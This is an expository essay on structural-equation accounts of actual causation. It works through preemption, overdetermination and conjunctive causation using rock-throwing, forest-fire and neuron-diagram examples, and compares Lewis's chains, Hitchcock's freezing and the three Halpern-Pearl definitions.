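# Preemption and Overdetermination in Structural-Equation Accounts of Actual Causation

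## What are preemption and overdetermination, and how does a causal model represent them?

Actual causation is the relation between a particular event and another that it brought about, such as a lightning strike and the forest fire it started. Someone can accept a general claim such as "smoking causes cancer" without knowing why a particular patient fell ill. Judges and juries need to identify actual causes when they decide who is liable for a loss, as does anyone who explains an event after the fact. Actual causation has proved hard to define. Most recent attempts use structural equations, which describe how each thing in a situation depends on the others.

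Nearly all of these attempts start from an idea David Hume stated in 1748: "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed." Lawyers call this the but-for test, under which an event C is a cause of an event E if E would not have happened without C. In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) describe it as perhaps the most widely used test of actual causation in tort cases, which are civil suits over injury and damage.

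The test works well in simple cases. *Pearl on Actual Causation* (Hitchcock 2021) begins with one in which Suzy throws a rock at a window, the window breaks, and nobody else is around. If Suzy had not thrown, the window would not have broken, so her throw caused the breaking. The test also gets the direction of causation right. If the window had somehow not broken, Suzy would still have thrown, so the breaking did not cause the throw. This second judgement depends on a convention about counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if something had been different. The philosopher David Lewis, whose 1973 theory set the terms for most later work, ruled out "backtracking", so we suppose the change, leave the past as it was, and reason only forwards from there.

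In early preemption, something cuts off a backup process before the effect occurs. Suppose Billy also has a rock, but he lets Suzy go first and will throw only if she does not. She throws, so he does not, and the window breaks. It seems plain that Suzy's throw broke the window, yet the but-for test does not count it as a cause, because without her throw Billy would have thrown his rock and broken the window.

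In late preemption, only the effect itself stops the backup. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a window, but Suzy throws a moment sooner. Her rock smashes the window, and Billy's passes through where the glass had been. The test fails again, because the window would have broken without Suzy's throw. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl 2008) takes an example from the legal literature in which two fires advance on a house and fire A burns it down before fire B arrives. Many juries would hold fire A responsible, though the house would have burned down without it.

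In symmetric overdetermination, two or more events are each sufficient for the effect and contribute to it in the same way, so none preempts the others. For example, two rocks might strike a window at the same instant. If either throw had not happened, the other would still have broken the window, so the but-for test counts neither throw as a cause.

Now suppose that the pane is too thick for one rock to break and breaks only because two land together. This is conjunctive causation, in which two or more events together produce an effect and each is needed. If either Suzy or Billy had not thrown, the window would have survived, so the but-for test counts both throws as causes. This is the only one of the four patterns in which the test succeeds.

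Hitchcock dates the discovery that the but-for test fails on preemption to 1925 at the latest. In all three failures, the test's only error is to miss causes. When Billy's rock arrives late, the test fails to count Suzy's throw as a cause, but it correctly excludes Billy's. Lewis concluded that this kind of dependence is sufficient but not necessary for causation. A better definition must therefore be more permissive than the but-for test, and the difficulty is to make it count Suzy's throw without also counting Billy's.

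### The parts of a causal model

Specifying exactly how to loosen the test requires an exact description of the situation, which structural equations provide. The geneticist Sewall Wright used them in the 1920s, and they became standard in the social sciences. Philosophers and computer scientists now discuss actual causation using a version developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

A model starts with variables, each of which has a range, the set of values it can take. A range of 0 and 1 is enough for an event that either occurs or does not, but ranges can be larger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes a gas grill whose knob runs from 0 (off) to 3 (high). A particular event corresponds to a variable having a particular value. If ST stands for Suzy's throw, then ST = 1 is the event of her throwing and ST = 0 is the state of affairs in which she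 does not.

Each structural equation in the model sets the value of the variable on its left from the values of the variables on its right, and the dependence runs one way only. Halpern and Pearl compare the equals sign to an assignment statement in a programming language. For example, the equation for a barometer's reading has air pressure on its right-hand side, because a fall in pressure lowers the reading. We could rearrange the equation algebraically to put pressure on the left, but it would then be false as a structural equation, since moving the needle by hand does not change the air pressure.

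Variables that have an equation in the model are endogenous. The others are exogenous, meaning that factors outside the model determine their values. In a model of a forest fire, the exogenous variables might cover the dryness of the wood, the oxygen in the air and whatever led the lightning to strike. A context is one assignment of values to all the exogenous variables. The modeller chooses which factors to treat as exogenous, and a later section examines how much depends on that choice. In the formal definition that Halpern and Pearl use, a signature lists the exogenous variables, the endogenous variables and the range of each. A causal model is a signature together with one function for each endogenous variable, which determines that variable's value from the values of all the others.

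Halpern and Pearl then require the equations to be acyclic, as does nearly every author in this literature. This means that the endogenous variables can be ordered so that each variable's equation uses only exogenous variables and earlier endogenous variables. Given a context, the equations then have exactly one solution, because the first variable depends only on the context, and each later variable depends only on the context and on variables whose values are already fixed. Cyclic equations may not have exactly one solution. If X and Y are binary, the pair X = Y and Y = X has two solutions, and the pair X = Y and Y = 1 − X has none. Halpern and Pearl think that the restriction is a minor limitation, because a modeller can always put times on events and so turn a feedback loop into a sequence.

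A model is often drawn as a graph, with a node for each variable and an arrow from X to Y whenever Y's equation really depends on X. The graph is convenient but leaves out much of the information in the equations. For example, the arrow from Suzy's throw to Billy's is the same whether her throwing makes him throw or stops him.

The last element, intervention, gives the equations their causal content. An intervention sets a variable to a value by replacing its equation and leaving the other equations alone. We write M[X ← x] for the model that results from setting X to x in model M. On the graph, this erases the arrows that lead into X, so the change can affect the variables that depend on X but not those on which X used to depend. This builds in Lewis's ban on backtracking. Setting a variable to the value it already has leaves every other value unchanged, and some later definitions rely on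 this. We can now state the but-for test exactly. X = x is a but-for cause of Y = y if X and Y actually have those values and there is some other value x′ such that, in M[X ← x′], Y no longer equals y.

### A forest fire

Take a forest that either lightning or an arsonist's match could set alight. Let L = 1 if lightning strikes, MD = 1 if the arsonist drops a lit match, and F = 1 if there is a fire. A single exogenous variable U has four possible values, (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). Its first component settles the lightning and its second the match. The equations are:

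- L = first component of U
- MD = second component of U
- F = max(L, MD)

The function max returns the larger of its inputs, so either lightning or a dropped match is enough for a fire. In the context (1,0), solving the equations in order gives L = 1, then MD = 0, then F = max(1, 0) = 1. Lightning struck, nobody dropped a match, and the forest burned. An intervention that prevents the lightning replaces the equation for L with L = 0 and leaves the other two unchanged, so F = max(0, 0) = 0. The fire depended on the lightning, so the lightning was a but-for cause of it.

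In the context (1,1), the lightning strikes and the arsonist also drops the match, so L = 1, MD = 1, and F = 1. Setting L to 0 gives F = max(0, 1) = 1, and setting MD to 0 gives F = max(1, 0) = 1. The fire disappears only when both are set to 0. Neither factor alone passes the but-for test, and definitions of actual causation differ on whether each factor is a cause or only the pair is.

Suppose finally that the wood is damp enough for a fire to need both. Halpern and Hitchcock call this the conjunctive model. It changes only the last equation, to F = min(L, MD), where min returns the smaller input. In context (1,1) the fire still occurs, but setting either variable to 0 now prevents it, so both factors pass. The two models have the same graph and the same actual values for all variables. Overdetermination and conjunctive causation differ only in the equation for F, which determines what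 would have happened if L or MD had been different.

The rock-throwing cases have the same structure. ST represents Suzy's throw, BT represents Billy's, and WB represents the window's breaking. The simplest models of the four patterns are as follows, with ST = 1 in each.

| Pattern | Billy's throw | Window | Window when we set ST to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early preemption | BT = 1 − ST | WB = max(ST, BT) | breaks |
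| Late preemption | BT = 1 | WB = max(ST, BT) | breaks |
| Symmetric overdetermination | BT = 1 | WB = max(ST, BT) | breaks |
| Conjunctive causation | BT = 1 | WB = min(ST, BT) | stays whole |

The model of early preemption has a distinctive equation, which makes Billy's throw depend on Suzy's. Late preemption and symmetric overdetermination, however, are represented by the same model. Hitchcock points out that this shared model is accurate in that it gets the actual events right and implies only true counterfactuals. But it treats Suzy and Billy alike, so any definition that counts Suzy's throw as a cause using this model must count Billy's too. To tell the two cases apart, a modeller has to add more variables.

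### Neuron diagrams

Many philosophers, including Lewis, draw their cases in a different notation, the neuron diagram. It shows imaginary nerve cells, each of which fires or stays silent. An arrow from one cell to another is a stimulating connection, through which the first cell makes the second fire. A line ending in a dot is an inhibiting connection, which keeps the second cell silent. Authors usually shade the cells that fire, and time runs from left to right.

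In the standard diagram of early preemption, two cells, C and A, both fire at the start. C stimulates D, which stimulates E. A is connected to B, which would also stimulate E, but C inhibits B, so B stays silent. E fires because of C, but if C had been silent, E would still have fired, through B. The equations are D = C, B = min(A, 1 − C) and E = max(D, B). Andreas and Guenther (2022), in *Actual Causation*, translate the simpler diagram of overdetermination, in which two firing cells each stimulate a third. Their model consists of a list of which cells fire and the equation e = c ∨ a, where ∨ means "or". Setting both c and a to silent makes e silent too.

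Neuron diagrams and causal graphs show different things. A shaded neuron diagram depicts one context, and its circles stand for events that did or did not occur. The nodes of a causal graph stand for variables, whatever their values, so the graph does not show whether there was a fire. Halpern and Pearl note that neuron diagrams can express only dependences built from on-off inputs that stimulate or inhibit, while a structural equation can be any function. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest that the lack of a better tool had seriously held the subject back.

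### What goes in and what comes out

Defining causation in terms of equations that already describe causal relationships looks circular, but Halpern and Pearl reply that they never meant to reduce causation to something non-causal. Their models contain general knowledge of the sort one could get from physics, such as the fact that lightning can start forest fires. The definition combines this knowledge with the details of one scenario to determine what caused a single event, for instance whether arson caused the fire of June 10, 2000.

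Halpern and Hitchcock's version of the reply seems better. An equation covers the results of every intervention the model can represent, whatever actually happened. F = max(L, MD) holds both on a day with no fire and on a day when the forest burns, and it does not specify what started any fire. In the worked example, the equations stayed the same when the context changed, but the lightning stopped being a but-for cause. So the equations cannot have contained the verdict from the outset.

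This version matters because the contrast between general knowledge and particular events does not quite fit the examples. The model of Suzy and Billy describes two children at one place and time and contains no generalization. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's illustration, Suzy throws her rock and Billy only holds his, but the graph still has an arrow from Billy's variable to the window's. The arrow means only that Billy's throwing could have made a difference, not that his inaction broke the window. Another of the encyclopedia's entries, *The Metaphysics of Causation*, uses "influence" for the relation between variables and "causation" for the relation between events. Hitchcock describes actual causation as an overlay on a more basic causal structure. We could know that structure completely and predict the result of every intervention, yet still have no agreed account of which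 events were the actual causes.

This answer will satisfy only those who don't require a full reduction of causation. Lewis wanted to analyse causation in terms of counterfactuals, and counterfactuals in terms of laws and the similarity between possible worlds, without relying on any causal notion. For anyone who shares that aim, the charge of circularity can return in the requirements on a suitable model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) notes that Hitchcock once required a model to have enough variables to capture the "essential structure" of the situation. This presumably means its causal structure, which a reductionist hoped to derive from the model.

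Ned Hall, who devised the best-known version of the late-preemption case, raises a different doubt, that causal models only represent counterfactuals we already understand. The equation F = max(L, MD) is equivalent to four conditionals, one for each combination of lightning and match. There would have been no fire if neither had occurred, and there would have been one if either or both had. Someone who can judge those four conditionals already knows everything the equation contains. Setting L to 0 is then a convenient way of asking what would have happened without the lightning.

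The strength of Hall's point depends on how one interprets the equations. Hitchcock and the philosopher James Woodward have read them as sets of counterfactuals, which more or less grants the point. Pearl takes them as primitive descriptions of mechanisms, from which the counterfactuals follow. Nobody has settled the matter. McDonald, in *Causal Models and Metaphysics*, quotes the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow's 2016 complaint that "relatively little has been done" to make clear what accepting a model commits a person to about the world.

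The two readings give different results in some cases. In the gas grill example, the gas is on high, the igniter is pressed and the meat is in place. The gas level sets the flame, and the flame sets how well the meat cooks, so the flame is at 3 and the meat is well done. If an intervention sets the flame to 3 and the gas is then turned down to 2, the meat still comes out well done, because the flame no longer depends on the gas. Without the intervention, turning the gas down to 2 lowers the flame to 2 and the meat comes out medium. So the statement "if the flame were at 3, then if the gas were at 2, the meat would be well done" is true, and the flame is in fact at 3, but it is false that if the gas were at 2, the meat would be well done. Ordinary conditionals are not supposed to behave like this, and the standard logics of counterfactuals, which Lewis and Robert Stalnaker developed, do not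 allow it.

Such oddities arise when one conditional sits inside another, which the definitions of actual cause mostly don't require. They do require considering several changes at once, such as whether the window would have broken if Suzy had not thrown and Billy had still held back. English can express this, if clumsily, so Hall seems to be right about the content of the models in the cases that matter here. The models' advantage is practical. Once someone has written down the equations, anyone can work out the answer to such a question, and two people who disagree about a case can find the equation or missing variable on which they differ.

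Hall's point also limits definitions built on the equations. If a model contains only a pattern of counterfactuals, then a definition that uses only the model must give the same verdict on any two situations that share a pattern, even if people judge them differently.

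## How is the cause found in early preemption?

The neuron network for early preemption has the equations D = C, B = min(A, 1 − C) and E = max(B, D). Cells A and C both fire, so D = 1, B = 0 and E = 1. C makes E fire through D, while the backup cell B does not fire.

E does not depend on C, because B would have fired if C had not. E does not depend on A either, because setting A to 0 leaves B at 0 and D at 1, so E still fires. The but-for test therefore does not distinguish the cause from the backup.

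### Lewis's chain of dependences

In *Causation*, Lewis (1973) kept the but-for test but applied it one step at a time. On his account, one event causes another if a causal chain leads from the first to the second. A causal chain is a finite sequence of actual events in which each event after the first would not have occurred without the one before it.

In the network, D depends on C, because setting C to 0 makes D silent. E depends on D, because setting D to 0 while C fires leaves B silent, so E = max(0, 0) = 0. The chain from C through D to E makes C a cause of E. No chain starts from A, because setting A to 0 while C fires changes no other variable.

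On Lewis's theory, E depends on D because if D had not fired, C would still have fired and inhibited B, so E would not have fired. Lewis evaluates this counterfactual at the possible worlds most similar to ours. These normally match ours until just before D fires, when a small violation of the laws of nature keeps D silent. Some violation is unavoidable if the world is deterministic, and an earlier one would shorten the stretch of perfectly matching history, usually for no gain. Someone might object that if D had been silent, that would have been because C was silent, and then B and E would have fired. Lewis replied that this reasoning backtracks from D's silence to an earlier cause.

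Lewis's definition makes causation transitive, so that whenever c causes d and d causes e, c also causes e, because two chains joined end to end make another chain. Lewis welcomed this, but Hitchcock (2001), in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs*, considers an example of Ned Hall's in which transitivity seems to fail. A boulder breaks loose and rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker would not have ducked if the boulder had not fallen, and would have died if he had not ducked. By Lewis's definition, the boulder's fall caused the hiker to survive. Lewis accepted conclusions of this sort, but few other people do.

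Hitchcock compares this with a preemption story in which a trainee assassin shoots a victim, and a supervisor would have fired if the trainee had lost his nerve. People readily judge that the trainee's shot caused the death. But the chain that supports this judgement runs through the bullet's presence in mid-air, which the story never mentions, and we have to imagine the bullet vanishing after it is fired. In the boulder story, the middle event is the duck, which the story does mention, and anyone can imagine the hiker failing to duck. If people judged causation by looking for chains, it would be odd for them to find the obscure chain in the assassin story but miss the obvious one in the boulder story.

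I think this is good evidence that chains do not explain the judgement about preemption, though it does not refute transitivity. Hitchcock claims only that we do not need transitivity if preemption has another solution.

### Freezing the backup

Structural-equation accounts set C to 0 while holding B at its actual value, 0. Then D = 0 and E = max(0, 0) = 0, so if C had not fired and B had still not fired, E would not have fired. If we keep B at 0 and return C to 1, E fires again. E therefore depends on C when B is held fixed, which makes C a cause. Hitchcock later called holding B fixed in this way "freezing" a path.

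| Change to the network | A | C | D | B | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Set C to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Set D to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set C to 0 and freeze B at 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set A to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Freezing variables at their actual values does not make A a cause. Setting A to 0 leaves B, C and D at their actual values whether or not we freeze them, so E still fires. E would depend on A only if we changed some variable from its actual value, for instance by silencing C. The first two Halpern-Pearl definitions allow such changes and therefore need extra conditions, which the next section gives.

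Hitchcock's 2001 definition makes freezing a general rule. A route from X to Z is a sequence of variables that starts with X and ends with Z, in which each variable appears in the equation for the next. A route is active if Z depends on X when every variable that lies on another route from X to Z, but not on this one, has its equation replaced by its actual value. One event is a cause of another if an active route connects their variables in an appropriate model. For Hitchcock, an appropriate model implies no false counterfactuals, does not treat a single event as two events that cause one another, and leaves out possibilities too remote to take seriously.

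Two routes lead from C to E. The route through D is active, as we have just seen. The route through B is inactive, because when we freeze D at 1 to test it, E fires whether or not C does. The only route from A to E runs through B, so there is nothing to freeze when testing it. This route is also inactive, because E does not depend on A.

Freezing also works in models that contain no chain of dependence for Lewis to use. *A Proposed Probabilistic Extension of the Halpern and Pearl Definition* (Fenton-Glynn 2016) describes two mafia bosses, Corleone and Barzini, who each order a gunman to kill the same police chief. Corleone's man, Sonny, arrives first and shoots him, so Barzini's man, Turk, never fires. In the model, Sonny shoots if Corleone gives the order, Turk shoots if Barzini gives the order and Sonny does not shoot, and the chief dies if either man shoots. If we set Sonny's shot to 0,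 Turk shoots and the chief still dies. The death therefore does not depend on Sonny's shot, and Lewis would have to add a later event, such as the bullet in flight, to complete the chain. Freezing does not need the extra event. If we hold fixed that Turk did not shoot, the chief would have lived if Corleone had not given his order, so that order counts as a cause. Barzini's order does not, because without it Turk would still not have shot and Sonny still would have.

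Hitchcock adds that freezing would work even if the assassins killed by magic, with no intermediate event between the act and the death. This matters to philosophers who think causation at a distance is possible.

As most people expect, the boulder does not count as a cause of the hiker's survival. It affects his survival directly, as a threat, and indirectly, by making him duck. To test the direct route, we hold his ducking fixed, and he survives whether or not the boulder falls. To test the indirect route, we would have to block the direct one, but it has no intermediate variable to hold fixed. That leaves the but-for test, and he would also have survived if the boulder had not fallen.

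This verdict is less secure than the one about C. Suppose we add a variable for whether the boulder is one metre from the hiker's head, too late for him to duck. If we hold that variable at 1 and remove the fall, the hiker has no warning, does not duck and dies. The route through the duck becomes active, and the fall becomes a cause of his survival. Hitchcock excludes the variable because he considers a boulder reaching that point without falling too far-fetched. That may be right, but then the account avoids transitivity partly through a judgement about which variables to include. A later section examines that judgement.

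Pearl's 1998 "causal beam" was the starting point for all the Halpern-Pearl definitions. Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) explains that, roughly, Pearl counted an event as an actual cause only if the effect depended on it with other variables at their actual values. If the dependence appeared only at other values, he called the event a contributory cause. He gave up the definition because of problem cases. In one, two people vote for a measure that needs one vote, a machine adds up the votes, and neither vote is a cause of either kind under the definition.

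Stephen Yablo proposed in 2002 that an effect depends on its cause once we hold certain facts fixed. Hitchcock (2007) observes in *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason* that Yablo's theory and his own treat early preemption in essentially the same way, although for Yablo an active route is not always enough for causation.

### Why hold B fixed?

If C had not fired, B would have. It can therefore seem like cheating to suppose that both were silent.

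Hitchcock replies that when we ask what would have happened without C, we must let C's effects change unless we specify otherwise, or nothing would ever depend on anything. But we can still explicitly suppose that C and B were both silent, and the equations determine what would have happened in that case.

We freeze B because C affects E in two ways that cancel out. Silencing C removes the stimulus through D, but it also stops the inhibition of B, so the but-for test finds no difference in E. Freezing B removes the effect through B and leaves only the effect through D. We can do this without first knowing that C caused B's silence, since the equations already show that B depends on C. The procedure therefore does not assume the kind of causal fact it is meant to establish.

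This explains why we fix B at some value, but not why that value should be 0. Halpern, discussing the rock-throwing case, says that what matters is what actually happened. To show that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy did not, we point out that her rock hit it and his didn't. Similarly, B did not fire, so whatever made E fire did so without B.

The table suggests a further reply to anyone who accepts Lewis's solution. His claim that E depends on D also requires a situation in which neither D nor B fires. The rows for setting D to 0 and for freezing B have the same values for D, B and E, and differ only in whether C fires. Lewis needs one departure from the normal course of events to reach that situation, but freezing B needs two, one for C and one for B.

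Sander Beckers and Joost Vennekens think that the extra departure is a mistake. In *Counterfactual dependency and actual causation in CP-logic and structural models* (2012), they require that C's absence alone explain every difference between the actual world and the imagined one. If C is absent and B is silent anyway, C's absence cannot explain B's silence. They apply this to Hitchcock's story in which an assassin poisons a victim's coffee and a backup would otherwise have done so. Since the victim would certainly have died anyway, they conclude that the assassin did not cause the death. They suggest that people disagree because they tacitly assume that the backup might have failed. If the model includes some chance that the backup fails, their definition counts the assassin as a cause.

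They are right that people often doubt a backup, but I don't think this explains the judgement. If we learned that the backup assassin was perfectly reliable, we would still say that the first assassin killed the victim. Their verdict also leaves the death without any cause in the model, since the backup did nothing. Their better argument is that freezing gives the wrong answer in other stories with the same equations, where people do not see a cause. A later section discusses those cases.

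### When the influence runs along two paths

Halpern shows a more technical flaw in Hitchcock's definition with a different network, in which the letters stand for new variables. The context sets A to 1, and the equations are B = A, C = A and D = max(B, C), so all four variables equal 1. If we set A to 0, then B, C and D all become 0, so A is a but-for cause of D. The example involves no preemption.

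Yet neither path from A to D is active. To test the path through B, we freeze C at 1, and D is then 1 whatever the value of A. To test the path through C, we freeze B at 1, with the same result. So A is not a cause under Hitchcock's definition, although the effect would not have occurred without it. Each test holds the other path fixed as if it would have worked without A, when in fact both would have failed.

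Hitchcock's 2001 paper contains a weaker version of the definition that avoids this result. It allows variables off the path to take non-actual values, as long as this does not change the values on the path. We may then set C to 0, because B and D both stay at 1 while A is 1. With C at 0, D depends on A. Halpern objects that this gives up the restriction to actual values, which made freezing attractive.

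Hitchcock suggests a better repair in a footnote to his 2007 paper, which is to let a route consist of several paths. If the route from A to D includes both B and C, we freeze nothing, and D depends on A. In the early preemption network we can still choose the route through D alone and freeze B. With this change, the test no longer needs to mention routes. An event is a cause if the effect depends on it when we freeze some set of other variables, possibly empty, at their actual values. Halpern's 2015 definition takes the same form when the candidate cause is a single event.

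## What do the three Halpern-Pearl definitions say?

Halpern and Pearl's first two definitions, from 2001 and 2005, also let us set other variables to values they did not actually take, so they need an extra clause to stop a backup from counting as a cause. Halpern's 2015 definition removes both that freedom and the clause. Most authors call the three definitions original, updated and modified. They share AC1 and AC3 and differ only in AC2, the test of dependence.

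We write (M, u) ⊨ φ when φ is true in model M and context u, and (M, u) ⊨ [Y ← y]φ when φ would be true after an intervention that sets Y to y. The symbol ¬ means "not". X can be a single variable or a set of them, with x giving a value for each. Then X = x is an actual cause of φ in (M, u) if three conditions hold:

- **AC1.** (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ. The candidate cause and the effect both happened.
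- **AC2.** The effect depends on the candidate cause, in one of the three senses given below.
- **AC3.** X is minimal, so no smaller set of these events satisfies AC1 and AC2.

AC3 excludes irrelevant events from a cause. If dropping a lit match caused a fire, then dropping the match and sneezing would also pass AC1 and AC2, since undoing both prevents the fire. AC3 rejects the pair because dropping the match satisfies both conditions on its own. When a minimal set contains several events, each of them is part of a cause.

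Halpern and Pearl let the effect be any combination of events joined by "and", "or" and "not", but they allow only "and" within a cause. They argue that once we know all the facts, "A or B caused it" could only mean that A caused it or that B did.

### Three versions of AC2

In the original definition, we split the endogenous variables into two groups, Z and W. Z contains the candidate cause and, roughly, the variables through which it brings about the effect, which Halpern and Pearl call the active causal process. W contains everything else. The candidate passes AC2 if there is some split, some setting w of the variables in W and some alternative value x′ of X for which both of these hold:

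- **AC2(a).** (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ. With W set to w, changing the candidate cause removes the effect.
- **AC2(b).** (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W ← w, Z′ ← z*]φ for every subset Z′ of Z, where z* gives the actual values. With W still set to w, the effect occurs if the candidate cause has its actual value, even if we also return any other variables in Z to their actual values.

AC2(a) applies the but-for test under a contingency. AC2(b), a sufficiency clause, requires the candidate cause to be enough for the effect under that same contingency. The triple (W, w, x′) is called the witness.

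The updated definition keeps AC2(a) and strengthens the other clause:

- **Updated AC2(b).** (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W′ ← w, Z′ ← z*]φ for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of Z. The effect must also occur when we make only some of the changes in the contingency and let the equations settle the rest of W.

The modified definition has a single condition:

- **Modified AC2.** There is a set W of variables, with actual values w*, and an alternative value x′ such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w*]¬φ.

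This definition does not mention Z, so W need not contain everything outside it. It also needs no sufficiency clause, because if every variable in W has its actual value, returning X to its actual value restores the actual situation, in which the effect occurred.

Halpern and Pearl knew in 2001 that freezing variables at their actual values would satisfy AC2(b) automatically. They allowed other values because of overdetermination. In their example, two arsonists each drop a match in a dry forest, and either match is enough to burn it down. If we freeze the second match at its actual value, the forest burns whatever the first arsonist does. The fire depends on the first match only if we suppose that the second arsonist dropped nothing. Under that supposition the first match still burns the forest, so AC2(b) holds and each match is a cause. Under the modified definition, only the two matches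 together are a cause, as a later section discusses.

In *Three Concepts of Actual Causation*, Fischer sorts accounts by whether they allow non-actual settings. Accounts that allow them have generally seemed more powerful because they capture overdetermination, but critics have found them too permissive.

### The early preemption network

In the network from the previous section, D = C, B = min(A, 1 − C) and E = max(B, D), and A and C both fire. Freezing B at 0 makes E depend on C, which gives a witness under all three definitions. W contains only B, which keeps its actual value, so AC2(b) holds in both forms.

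The original and updated definitions also accept a different witness, in which we set A to 0. Without A, the backup B cannot fire, so E depends on C. The modified definition does not allow this witness, because A actually fired. If we hold A at 1 and set C to 0, B fires and so does E.

We can put A and B in W at their actual values. The active causal process, Z, is then C, D and E, and all three change when we silence C. Halpern and Pearl prove that every variable in a minimal Z lies on a path from the cause to the effect.

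The backup A satisfies AC2(a) because, when we set C to 0, E fires if and only if A does. The next table gives the state of E under this contingency and two others.

| Contingency | A = 0 | A = 1 | A = 1, with B held at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | fires | fires | fires |
| C set to 0 | silent | fires | silent |
| D set to 0 | silent | silent | silent |

With C set to 0, A fails AC2(b), as the last column shows. B belongs to Z, and returning it to its actual value of 0 stops E from firing even though A fires. If AC2(b) required only that E fire when A does, without checking subsets of Z, the backup, A, would count as a cause.

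If D is set to 0, E does not fire whatever A does. AC2(a) is therefore not enough by itself, because any event that happened, even one with no connection to E, would pass it under this contingency.

No other contingency makes A a cause. AC2(a) requires that E not fire when A does not, so D must not fire either. D does not depend on A, so it still does not fire when A does. E can then fire only through B, and holding B at 0 prevents that. A therefore fails AC2(b) under the original definition, and also under the updated one, whose version of the clause is stricter.

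Under the modified definition, A fails the dependence test itself, because holding variables at their actual values never makes E depend on A. The same clauses handle the Suzy and Billy case once the model has enough variables, which the next section covers.

### Why AC2(b) is not stricter

AC2(b) requires the effect to persist but allows the variables in Z to change. Halpern and Pearl considered requiring those variables to keep their actual values, which would make the clause easier to check. But this stricter rule gives the wrong result for the voting machine that was a counterexample to Pearl's causal beam. Both people voted in favour, so the machine recorded a total of 2. To show that the outcome depends on the first vote, we suppose that the second person voted against, which lowers the total to 1. One vote is still enough to pass the measure, so AC2(b) holds. Under the stricter rule,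 the change in the total would disqualify the contingency, and neither vote would be a cause.

A definition could also require the candidate cause to guarantee the effect at every setting of W, which Halpern and Pearl call strong causation. Suppose each arsonist could also have called the fire department, which would have saved the forest whatever the other one did. Although neither called, the first match no longer guarantees the fire at every setting of the second arsonist's variable, so it is not a strong cause by itself. It would be odd if the mere possibility of a call kept the match from being a cause of the fire.

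### The loaded gun

Mark Hopkins and Pearl found the case that led to the updated definition. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads his own gun and shoots. The letters now stand for these events, with D for the prisoner's death, and the equation is D = (A ∧ B) ∨ C, where ∧ means "and". A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C loads and shoots, so A = 1, B = 0, C = 1 and D = 1.

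C's shot is a but-for cause of the death. Under the original definition, loading B's gun is also a cause, though it should not be, because nobody fired that gun. With B and C in W, set so that B shoots and C does not, the prisoner dies if A loaded the gun and lives if A did not, so AC2(a) holds. AC2(b) also holds, because Z contains only A and D, and restoring their actual values does not save the prisoner.

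This contingency both removes the real killer and supplies the shot that the loaded gun needed. The updated AC2(b) requires us to check these changes separately. If we set C to 0 and leave B alone, B does not shoot and the prisoner lives, although A loaded the gun, so the clause fails. No other contingency would help, because the death depends on the loading only when B shoots and C does not. The modified definition does not let us suppose that B shot, and without that shot the loading makes no difference.

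A modeller could have fixed this case without changing the definition. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) discusses a lock in Utrecht that an operator opens for migrating fish. The public watch an underwater camera and ring an online doorbell when they see a fish, and the operator can watch the camera too. The lock fails to open if the electricity fails, or if the public and the operator both fail to act. Suppose the electricity and the public fail but the operator does not. The lock's equation has the same form as the gun's, and under the original definition the public's failure is a cause of the lock's staying shut.

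We can now add a variable for "the alert failed", which equals 1 only if both the public and the operator fail. Its actual value is 0. If we suppose that the electricity worked and the operator failed, AC2(b) lets us hold the new variable at 0, and then the lock opens. The public's failure is therefore no longer a cause. A variable for whether B's gun went off would do the same in the prisoner example. In the early preemption network, cell B already plays this role.

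Caltais and colleagues regard this sensitivity as desirable, since an intermediate variable represents something real that could be changed on its own. That is reasonable for a component that can break down by itself, but less convincing for the prisoner, where both models give the same outcome for every combination of loading and shooting. The updated definition gives the right answer with either model, which seems a good enough reason to prefer it.

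### Weslake's lamp

The philosopher Brad Weslake devised a counterexample to the updated definition too. Three switches, A, B and C, each have positions −1, 0 and 1. A lamp is on if at least two switches are in the same position. The actual settings are A = 1 and B = C = −1, so the lamp is on.

B and C are but-for causes, because moving either one to 0 leaves all three switches in different positions. A's position is also a cause under both the original and the updated definitions, although A matches neither of the others and seems to contribute nothing. If B had been at 1, A and B would match and the lamp would be on, while moving A to 0 would turn it off, so AC2(a) holds. The updated AC2(b) does not rule A out, because the lamp is on whether we change B, which makes it match A, or leave it matching C.

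The modified definition gives the expected answer, because with B and C at their actual positions the lamp is on wherever A is.

Extra variables would have solved this problem, as with the gun. The model could have one variable for each pair of switches, equal to 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The lamp depends on A only under a contingency that removes the match between B and C. Under that contingency, holding the other two match variables at their actual value of 0 turns the lamp off, so AC2(b) fails for A.

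Halpern points out that the equation also fits a different story, in which the lamp is on if some position has no switch in it. With three switches and three positions, this happens exactly when two switches match. In this story it seems reasonable to call A = 1 a cause, since A is one of the switches that left position 0 empty. Under the modified definition, A = 1 counts as a cause only if we add variables to the model. Suppose we add one for each position, equal to 1 if the position is empty and 0 otherwise. Only the variable for position 0 then equals 1. If we hold the other two position variables at 0 and move A to 0, all three equal 0 and the lamp goes off.

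The modified definition therefore also depends on a good choice of variables. Its advantage is that the simplest model gives the more natural verdict, and a modeller has to add to that model to get the unusual one.

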